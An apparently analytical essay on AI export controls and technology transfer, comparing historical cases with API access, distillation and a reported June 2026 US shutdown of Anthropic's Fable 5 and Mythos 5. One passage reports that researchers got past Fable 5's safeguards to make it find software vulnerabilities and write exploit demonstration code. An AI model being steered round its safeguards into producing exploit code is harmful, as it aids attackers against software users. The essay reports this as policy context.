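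If Congress had left the rules alone, American companies would probably still have lost some market share, because the Europeans already made comparable satellites. The new rules gave the Europeans protected customers and a reason to replace American parts. The rules were meant to keep American know-how from Chinese rocket engineers, and they may have done so, but we can't judge that from market shares. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), a trade expert said American companies had lost the market share permanently. This was too pessimistic about American satellite manufacturing as a whole, because SpaceX has since built most of the satellites in orbit, although mainly for its own network rather than for sale.

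### Judging what would have happened without the sale

Measuring how much a sale helped the buyer requires knowing how the buyer would have done over the same years without it, which nobody can observe. People usually compare the buyer before and after the sale instead, but this is misleading because the buyer would have been working on the problem anyway.

The studies of Bell's patents and of Chinese railways come closest to measuring the effect of a transfer, because they compare inventors or cities that received a technology with similar ones that didn't. But if knowledge spreads from a city that received train technology to one that didn't, the difference between them understates the transfer's effect. A comparison between cities also can't show how long China would have taken to build its own trains without the transfer.

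A sale also changes what the buyer does next. The Soviets dropped the 012B when they could copy the Nene, and China turned away from its own fast trains when it could buy foreign ones. We know how those projects stood when they lost support, but not what they would have become with the money and engineers that went into copying. Abandoned projects usually did badly in their last tests, but some might have succeeded with more work. The 012B, for example, was six hours short of passing its last test.

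How much a sale helped a rival also depends on which suppliers would otherwise have refused. If Kawasaki alone had refused to sell to China, the result would have been almost the same, but if all four suppliers had refused, China might have taken ten years instead of six. People arguing about whether "the sale" helped a rival often switch between these two cases without noticing.

Finally, famous cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the Nene because MiG-15s shot down American bombers. Companies have sold thousands of licences to foreign buyers who made the product for a while and never became rivals, but few books cover them. So we can't use these six cases to estimate how often buyers catch up, though they are more useful for seeing what a buyer needed to catch up.

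### What separates the cases, and how API access compares

In the table, the time runs from the first licence or contract to a comparable product of the buyer's own.

| Case | What the buyer got | What it could already do | Other sellers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fighter engines | finished engines | build jet engines, with German help | none in sight | 3 years |
| Japanese transistor radios | patent licence, technical teaching | make tape recorders | AT&T held the main patents | 2 years |
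| Chinese high-speed trains | trains, drawings, training | build a fast prototype | four in competition | 6 years |
| Chinese airliner engines | finished engines, work on outer parts | build fighter engines | very few | not reached by 2025 |
| Textile machinery under the ban | smuggled machines, emigrant workers | varied by country | British emigrants | varied by country |
| Satellites after 1999 | little from the United States | Europeans already made them | European companies | already close |

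The buyers that caught up quickly had been close to making the product themselves. Among AI customers, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and a few others that already train large models are in that position. A bank or a machine-tool manufacturer, like a railway company that bought a Nene jet engine in 1946, would be far from able to build its own.

They also got something they could learn to make the product from. API access looks poor by this standard, because a customer gets no drawings and can't take the model apart, so it has less to learn from than the Soviets had. The nearest equivalent in aviation would be a test bench in another country where a customer could set the throttle and read the thrust as often as it liked, but never see the engine. After a year, an engineer could know exactly how good the engine was but almost nothing about how to build one.

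API access differs from a sealed engine because a customer can distil the model by training its own model on the outputs, whereas thrust readings aren't enough to build a turbine. A buyer that can already train models therefore gains more technology from API access than it would from a sealed engine, though less than the Chinese train manufacturers received.

The quantity sold also matters more for AI than it did for engines. The Soviets didn't need 55 engines to copy one, so a smaller sale would have done little to protect Britain. A student model usually learns more from ten million answers than from ten thousand, at least until the gains tail off. An AI seller can therefore reduce what it passes on by limiting how much each customer may buy, if it can tell which accounts belong to the same customer.

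In the successful transfers, buyers gained much of their know-how through teaching and from skilled people. An AI developer's visiting engineers don't teach customers to train models. Customers learn more about that from published research and from employees who change jobs, and neither source depends on whether the API is open. A developer that refused to sell to a rival while its researchers moved there would be repeating the mistake Britain made in 1824, when it let skilled workers emigrate but kept restricting machinery exports.

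China got the train drawings because it was a huge customer and four suppliers wanted its business. There are several AI sellers too, and a large country could ask for weights, or for training in how to make models, as a condition of entering its market. AI companies now sell almost no weights for their best models, but the train manufacturers no doubt also preferred to sell only trains, and they still supplied the drawings.

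The Soviet copy of the Nene reached squadrons three years after the first licence and was still an excellent fighter engine two years later, so Kokotajlo's objection that a copy may be obsolete before it is finished doesn't apply to it. Leading AI models, however, are replaced within months. Suppose a follower needs four months to collect a leading model's answers, train on them and release the result, while the leader brings out a new model every three. The follower will always release imitations of models the leader has already replaced, but it can still improve at the leader's pace as long as it keeps getting access to each new model.

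COMAC is the closest case to most AI customers. Like COMAC, they build their own products around a component they can't make, their supplier is content for them to make the parts around it, and a foreign government can stop the deliveries. COMAC was better off in one respect, because the engines already on its aircraft kept working after the United States suspended the export licences in 2025, whereas a rented model stops working once access is cut off.

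## Access that can be withdrawn as a source of leverage

A seller whose customers can't easily replace its service can ask for something in return for continuing to provide it. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of power between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) and called it the influence effect. As Eichengreen (2026) explains, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman's example was Germany, which set out in the 1930s to dominate trade with smaller and weaker states, according to the journal American Affairs.

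Selling AI services can give the seller power over a customer even while the customer is catching up in income, because a customer that gains more from the service would lose more if the seller withdrew access.

### What a cut-off costs each side

Suppose access to the leading model is worth 100 a year to a customer after it has paid the bill. The best substitute is worth 70, and switching to it would cost 10 in rewriting and retesting software. If the seller cuts the customer off, the customer loses 40 in the first year and 30 in each later year, while the seller loses its profit margin on that customer, say 15 a year. To avoid losing the service for a year, the customer would do better to accept any demand that costs it less than 40.

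| Customer's best alternative | Customer's loss, first year | Customer's loss, later years | Seller's loss each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| A substitute worth 70 | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| A substitute worth 90 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| An equal model from a second supplier | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| An equal model already connected to its software | 0 | 0 | 15 |

With an equal second supplier, the seller has more to lose than the customer.

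The seller's leverage also depends on its price. If the seller in the original example charged 25 more, the service would be worth only 75 to the customer. A cut-off would then cost the customer 15 in the first year, and the seller would have a margin of 40 to lose. A seller that takes most of the gain as profit therefore has little leverage, and to get more it has to leave more of the gain to its customers.

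Hirschman also invented a way to measure how far a country depends on a few trading partners, as the Economist column *Free exchange* recounts. The measure is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, and competition authorities now use it to judge mergers. A firm that buys all its AI from one company scores 1, and a firm that splits its spending equally among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scores 0.33. But all three companies are American, so the second firm also scores 1 if we count by country. Splitting its spending protects it in a dispute with any one company, but hardly at all in a dispute with the US government.

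Competition among US sellers can even increase the government's leverage. It lowers prices, so foreign customers gain more from the service, and no single company can threaten them much. But if the government ordered all the US companies to cut off access at once, those customers would have only the best foreign substitute.

### Why rented access gives more control than a sale of weights

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways a state can exploit its authority over the hubs of an economic network. The state can collect information from the traffic (the panopticon effect) or deny its adversaries access (the chokepoint effect). The paper tests the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

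A company that rents out AI has both of these powers, and it can also limit how much each customer uses and change the model while customers are relying on it. Anthropic did all four with Fable 5 within about a month of its release. It kept customers' traffic for 30 days, and it switched the model off when the government restricted it. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that they had to buy credits. Anthropic had also added a new filter that blocked more harmless coding requests than before and sent blocked requests to an older model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

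A developer that has sold a copy of the weights cannot withdraw access to that copy. It can refuse to sell the next model, which gives it some leverage over a customer that wants to stay up to date. But the customer can keep using its copy after a refusal, and has until that copy becomes obsolete to find another supplier.

AI services are a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one respect. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival system with few members is nearly useless. A German manufacturer gets the same help from a model whether or not other firms use it, so it can switch to another model on its own.

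### The shutdown of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how an attacker could exploit it.

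The government learnt of this, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main provision, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

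Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Reuters reported. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic later found that all the other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code.

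Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

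### Whether access is an export

The letter cited two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

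Lawyers doubted that either provision covers the use of a model over the internet. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that official opinions from the department in 2009, 2011 and 2014 said remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreigner. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

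The government could argue that access amounts to an export because a customer can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, but the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation is also laborious, so it's hard to see why it should count for more.

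Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's authority. He thought that individual answers that help someone build a cyber weapon might count as controlled technology. He also noted that a control on the weights alone would have the clearest legal basis but wouldn't affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The US government therefore has a much easier way to restrict access than to restrict weights, which nobody can recall after a sale, but its legal power over access is doubtful and its power over weights is clearest.

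Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence and criteria he had used. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

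### Customers the government approved

The government relaxed its order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for another few days. Starting with Mythos 5 made sense as a way to help defenders, but the public went without the safer model for longer.

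On the same day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Associated Press counted roughly 20 customers, which OpenAI didn't name publicly. *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI accepted this as the quickest route to a general release, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making the arrangement the long-term default.

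Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of serious misuse, staff for joint research, and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

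Approved lists would let the government target customers much more precisely than the June order did. Under the order, it could hurt a foreign customer only by hurting American customers too. With a list, it could reward an ally's bank or exclude a rival's without affecting anyone else. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

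### The state's leverage and the company's

Anthropic had good reason to keep selling Fable 5, but in June the government overrode its wishes and used control over access that the company had built for other purposes. By contrast, OpenAI was using its own commercial leverage when it threatened to cut off Cursor, and other suppliers could easily replace OpenAI.

Carrying out such a threat costs a government less than it costs a company. In the earlier example, the seller loses 15 a year by cutting off a customer, while its government loses only the tax on that 15. But the government also has a broader interest in the industry's reputation. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in US AI companies in general.

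The episode shows that officials can shut off a leading model worldwide within hours, and that a developer will concede a lot to get its product back on sale. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the voluntary process. But the government got its concessions from Anthropic, and there is no sign that it asked foreign countries for anything, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a threat to withdraw AI would make an ally change its trade or defence policy.

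The shutdown also did less damage than a cut-off in the earlier example would. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, and most could return to Opus 4.8 with little effort. Even a customer without that fallback might have waited. At 100 a year, 18 days without the service costs about 5, while switching would cost 10 and leave the customer with a worse service. Waiting is cheaper for any interruption shorter than about 52 days, but nobody could tell customers in June how long this one would last.

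Mythos 5 was harder to replace than Fable 5. Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian security company Sequretek, said that losing Fable 5 would make hardly any difference to the industry but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). Losing access would also do more damage the longer customers had been building on a model. Res Publica asked what would have happened if European companies had spent months building critical systems on Fable 5 before losing access.

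### How buyers responded

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, called the shutdown the first use of what some had named a "kill switch" for foreign access to US AI. The shutdown alarmed politicians outside the United States. European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’* reported that Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, had declared that the AI war had begun. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called on European states to prioritize control of their digital dependencies.

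Most of the national programmes that people connected with the shutdown already existed. The European Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package only days before the shutdown, according to *Fable 5* (Szczepanski, 2026). India had launched four home-grown models earlier in the year and was already planning a much larger budget for the next stage of its AI programme, which is meant to support more model-building start-ups. Indian officials also planned to ask Washington for access through diplomatic channels. The shutdown probably strengthened the case for this spending, but planning a budget is only an early step towards building a model that could replace Fable 5.

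The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract would help against a supplier that breaks its word, but much less against a government that orders the supplier to cut off access. Europe also starts far behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Res Publica, lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and only a handful from Europe.

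There is much less evidence that firms changed what they bought. Law firms advised them to find every system that used the suspended models and prepare substitutes (for example, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), but we don't know how many followed the advice. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* notes that two large European companies, Thales and Telefónica, chose Google as their partner for "sovereign" cloud services in Germany and Spain. Both signed in May, before the shutdown, so their choices show what firms wanted when a cut-off was only a theoretical risk. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

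Open-weight models offer the most direct protection against a cut-off, and many of the strongest come from China. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that US export controls can't restrict them. A European firm that adopts one still has to own or rent chips, and it may depend on a Chinese developer for its next model.

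Even a partial move would lower Hirschman's index. A firm that buys all its AI from US companies scores 1 by country. If it shifts a quarter of its work to a model it runs itself, the score falls to about 0.63. The firm also learns to run a second system, so it can move the remaining work more cheaply if it has to.

### How use wears the power out

Farrell and Newman warned that states might overuse these tools and that their targets would respond. Suppose the customer in the first example could pay 3 a year towards a better substitute, worth 90 instead of 70. This would reduce the cost of a year-long cut-off from 40 to 20, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a cut-off is above 15% a year. A customer that puts the chance at 2% won't pay for it. If the customer sees the government cut off access once and raises its estimate to 20%, it will pay, and once the substitute exists, the seller's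 leverage is permanently halved. A government can therefore lose much of this leverage by using it once.

The leader also needs its customers' money. One customer's departure hardly matters to a large developer, but many customers may react to the same cut-off. An Indian official told Das and Aryan that a cut-off would reduce Anthropic's revenue in the long term. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* reported that India is Claude's second-largest market but accounts for only 5.8% of the use of Anthropic's chat service. So India has limited leverage by itself, as Hirschman would have expected of a single small partner. A group of countries that agreed to move their business together would have much more.

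Buyers can also look for something to withhold in return, because neither side has much to gain from cutting off access first if each can badly hurt the other. Asked in the House of Lords about Britain's dependence on US companies, the minister Baroness Lloyd said the government wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. The Netherlands already has such a technology, ASML's chipmaking machines.

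People disagree about how this leverage affects alliances. On one view, good access binds allies to the leader. Their firms build on US models because those models are better and the alternatives are years away, so their governments will avoid quarrels that could put the service at risk. European firms' buying habits and the small number of European models fit this view. On the other view, dependence turns into resentment as soon as the leader uses it. According to the article in Deccan Herald, India was denied sensitive technology after its 1974 nuclear test and again in later years, which eventually pushed it to develop its own. The June order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, which made it harder for allies to see it as a measure against China.

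Both views could turn out to be right over different periods. A country that has nothing comparable to buy can complain and still renew its contracts while it starts on a substitute that takes five years. Allies then stay bound to the US as long as the best US models are clearly better than what they can run themselves. If AI progress is fast, a few years of dependence may be all the leader needs. If the gap between leading and open-weight models stays small, the leader will gain more by supplying access reliably than by threatening to withdraw it, because customers who feel safe have little reason to pay for a substitute.

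## Choosing which countries may buy

A government that can cut off foreign customers can also decide in advance which countries may buy. If it cared only about its own country's income, it would allow every profitable sale. Political scientists have long argued about when a government has good reason to refuse a profitable sale because the buyer would gain more than the seller.

### When the buyer's gain matters

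Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* that states turn down profitable deals because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind that partner. Suppose a sale of AI services brings the seller 4 and the buyer 8. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 2 to the seller's government, which allows it. If k is 1.5, the deal is worth −2 and the government refuses. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies and high between enemies.

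Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, showed that states may behave this way even if they care only about their own wealth. In his model, two states trade and can then go to war. If war is too destructive for either to consider, they trade without worrying about who gains more. If war is an option, a state may refuse a profitable deal because its partner could use the extra wealth to attack it. On this view, a government should ask whether the buyer of an AI service can turn its gain into military force. That is hard to judge, since the same model can repair a hospital's software and find weaknesses in an air-defence system.

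Snidal (1991) argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that the worry fades as the number of states grows. In a simplified version of his argument, a country cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all other countries. If there is only one other country, the sale above leaves the seller 4 behind. If there are ten others and only one of them buys, their average gain is 0.8, and the seller comes out 3.2 ahead. Snidal acknowledged that the worry persists when a few large states matter much more than the rest. The United States and China are in that position in AI.

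In *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994), Gowa added that earning more from trade lets a country spend more on its armed forces, which makes its allies safer and its enemies less safe. Exporters ignore this effect when they set prices, so a government has a reason to encourage sales to allies and restrict sales to adversaries. This reasoning gives little guidance about neutral countries, and most of the argument over AI exports is about them.

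### A sale to a neutral country

Suppose the leader's economy produces 100, its rival's 80 and a neutral country's 40. The leader can sell the neutral country an AI service on the terms above. If the leader refuses, the rival may sell a weaker service instead, and the rival would then gain 4 and the neutral country 5.

| | Leader | Rival | Neutral | Leader ÷ rival | Leader ÷ neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
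| Leader sells | 104 | 80 | 48 | 1.30 | 2.17 |
| Leader refuses, rival has nothing to sell | 100 | 80 | 40 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Leader refuses, rival sells | 100 | 84 | 45 | 1.19 | 2.22 |

Refusing to sell to the neutral country keeps the leader further ahead of that country but narrows its lead over its rival. If the leader worries only about the rival, it should sell.

That changes if the neutral country passes some of the benefit on to the rival, for example by renting its data centres to the rival's companies. If the rival could have made the sale itself, the leader still does better by selling as long as the benefit passed on is worth less than about 7.4 to the rival. The limit is only 3.2 if the rival had nothing to sell. Much of the dispute in Washington is about two unknowns, how soon China could supply the rest of the world and how much of the benefit reaches China when the United States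 is the supplier.

### Rationing by country

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued an AI diffusion rule that divided countries into three groups and limited how much computing power each could buy (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, *Navigating New US AI Controls*, 2025). A US-led group could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national caps on the computing power they could import. A company from one of these countries could get more than six times its country's cap if it obtained a special security certification.

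The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This restriction didn't affect API customers.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that Trump was visiting the Middle East that week and that US executives were seeking AI investments there. The administration still aimed to deny advanced chips to adversaries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the older licence requirements for China in place. BIS also warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked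 breaking US export law.

Even so, the withdrawal opened a gap that let Chinese companies seek chips through their operations in other countries. About a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department issued weekend guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

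The administration was also willing to allow some direct chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips there. The exporter had to certify that US customers had enough of them and that making more for China wouldn't take factory capacity away from US orders. The buyer had to show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

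### Promoting exports

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages. Groups of companies could apply from April to June 2026. A group that keeps a standing offer for buyers anywhere must supply chips, data systems, models, security and applications, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Foreign companies may join unless they come from China or have Chinese owners. Commerce presumes a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. A group formed for a single deal needs to supply only the parts that deal requires, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

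Commerce favours proposals for markets where US involvement could decide whether a buyer chooses American or Chinese technology, as in the last row of the table. The programme offers approved groups introductions to foreign governments, faster licence reviews and help in applying for federal loans, and it does not forbid anything.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). (The government now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) Sixteen months after Trump's order, foreign buyers had a list of approved sellers, but being listed doesn't mean a group has sold anything.

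The programme changes the outcome only if the buyer would otherwise have bought Chinese technology, bought nothing or waited. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce already sells around the world, so its customers abroad don't by themselves show that the programme works.

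### Excluding customers by ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic went further than US law required. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could still buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic therefore barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where it doesn't sell. A Singapore software firm 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access, while one with a 40% Chinese shareholder could generally keep it.

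Anthropic's stated reasons were that Chinese law can force companies to share data with the intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models, including by distillation. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Whatever its effect on US security, the policy also denied a good tool to companies that compete with Anthropic.

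### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

A Chinese developer can train a model on advanced chips without owning them, by renting the chips in Malaysia and sending the finished weights home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a Commerce Department rule that restricts this, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts such a service. BIS decides on applications case by case.

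The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a twentieth of the number Microsoft used to train MAI-1-preview. Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the diffusion rule began to control a model's weights. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover projects far smaller than frontier training runs, such as adapting an existing model or serving it to customers.

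*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm AnJie Broad, notes that the text leaves unclear whether BIS will count each customer separately. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in one data centre, the operator needs a licence if BIS adds the companies' chips together, but not if it counts each company's chips separately. An operator can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing the work between sites that it runs as a single system.

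The rule also covers data centres whose customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. On a broad reading, these customers could include a Japanese firm that runs a model on rented chips and sells access to it in China. The rule would then restrict some API sales indirectly, by controlling the chips that process the requests.

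Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

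Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS set the deadline at 17 February 2027 in guidance on 1 December, according to Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. AnJie Broad warns that operators must have the licence by then and that a pending application isn't enough.

BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. Powell's model supports the exemption, since a better shopping recommendation is hard to turn into military force. Gowa's argument is less favourable to it, because a Chinese company can spend the profits from its shopping app on AI research.

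The legal basis is uncertain, because BIS's earlier advice that cloud services aren't exports also covered rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bill to extend export controls to remote access, which BIS had supported, hasn't become law. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

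The diffusion rule limited how much computing power neutral countries could have, while the 2026 rule mostly limits whom they may serve with it. The five countries that need licences may see little difference between the two rules.

### What each kind of sale transfers

| Sale | What the buyer gets | What the seller can withdraw | US restrictions in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | computing power for any purpose, for years | repairs and future deliveries | licence for China and many other countries |
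| Rented computing abroad | computing power while the contract lasts, and the weights of any model the buyer trains | future use | licence above the threshold if the customer is Chinese |
| A US model hosted in the buyer's country | use of the model under local data law, and perhaps the building and chips | the model and its updates | licence for the chips in some countries |
| API access | answers | future use | no general licence rule, so sellers choose |

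US policy is strictest about chips partly because a buyer can use them to train any model, and nobody can take them back. Chip rules are also easier to enforce, since few companies make the chips and each one has to cross a border. API access gives the buyer much less, and the seller can monitor how the buyer uses it. Export law also developed around goods and technical information, which is why the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models had such a weak legal basis.

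Sales that transfer more are not always restricted more tightly. A Chinese company gets more by buying H200s than by renting them in Malaysia, yet the administration agreed to consider H200 sales ten months before it restricted rentals. The November rule also formally removed the diffusion rule's control on weights, the kind of control with the clearest legal basis, though this matters little while US developers don't share their best weights.

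### The case for selling widely

In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives three reasons to promote exports. Exports would bring the US industry lasting revenue, let it take markets before Chinese suppliers can, and help it improve its products through wide use. He thinks the United States has only a few years to do this before China can make enough chips to export complete systems.

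His argument depends on early sales tying customers to American technology. Otherwise, a country that buys American AI now could still switch to Chinese AI later. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht doubts that software alone ties customers much, but expects a data centre to, because it is expensive and hard to put to other uses. A shared set of chips and software tools also makes it easier for the next project to use the same ones. But data centres need new chips every few years, and each replacement gives the customer another chance to change supplier.

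Customers fear the same ties that make them valuable to the United States. Leicht warned that US pressure could backfire with countries that want control over their own AI, and the June 2026 directive has given them more reason for concern. He suggests letting buyers run open-weight models on the imported hardware, or put part of it to other uses after a few years. He would also let some US developers keep their distance from the US government. Customers with this freedom are more likely to buy, but Washington has less leverage over them afterwards.

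*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper by White House economists, describes the administration's aim as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". It also examines whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. These ideas are somewhat in tension, because if US exports raise productivity abroad as much as at home, the United States could dominate the supply of AI without pulling away in income.

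### The case for restricting sales

Anthropic argues for tighter controls on China. In July 2026, its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the US lead at six to nine months, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). He said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies hadn't distilled US models. If he is right, sales and leaks to a rival can halve the leader's advantage. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 12-to-18-month estimate.

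Restrictions also push the rival to replace what it can't buy, as they did with satellites. Lin reports that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the November rule to widen the US lead at first, but thinks it could eventually leave China's AI industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter compared with the decade after.

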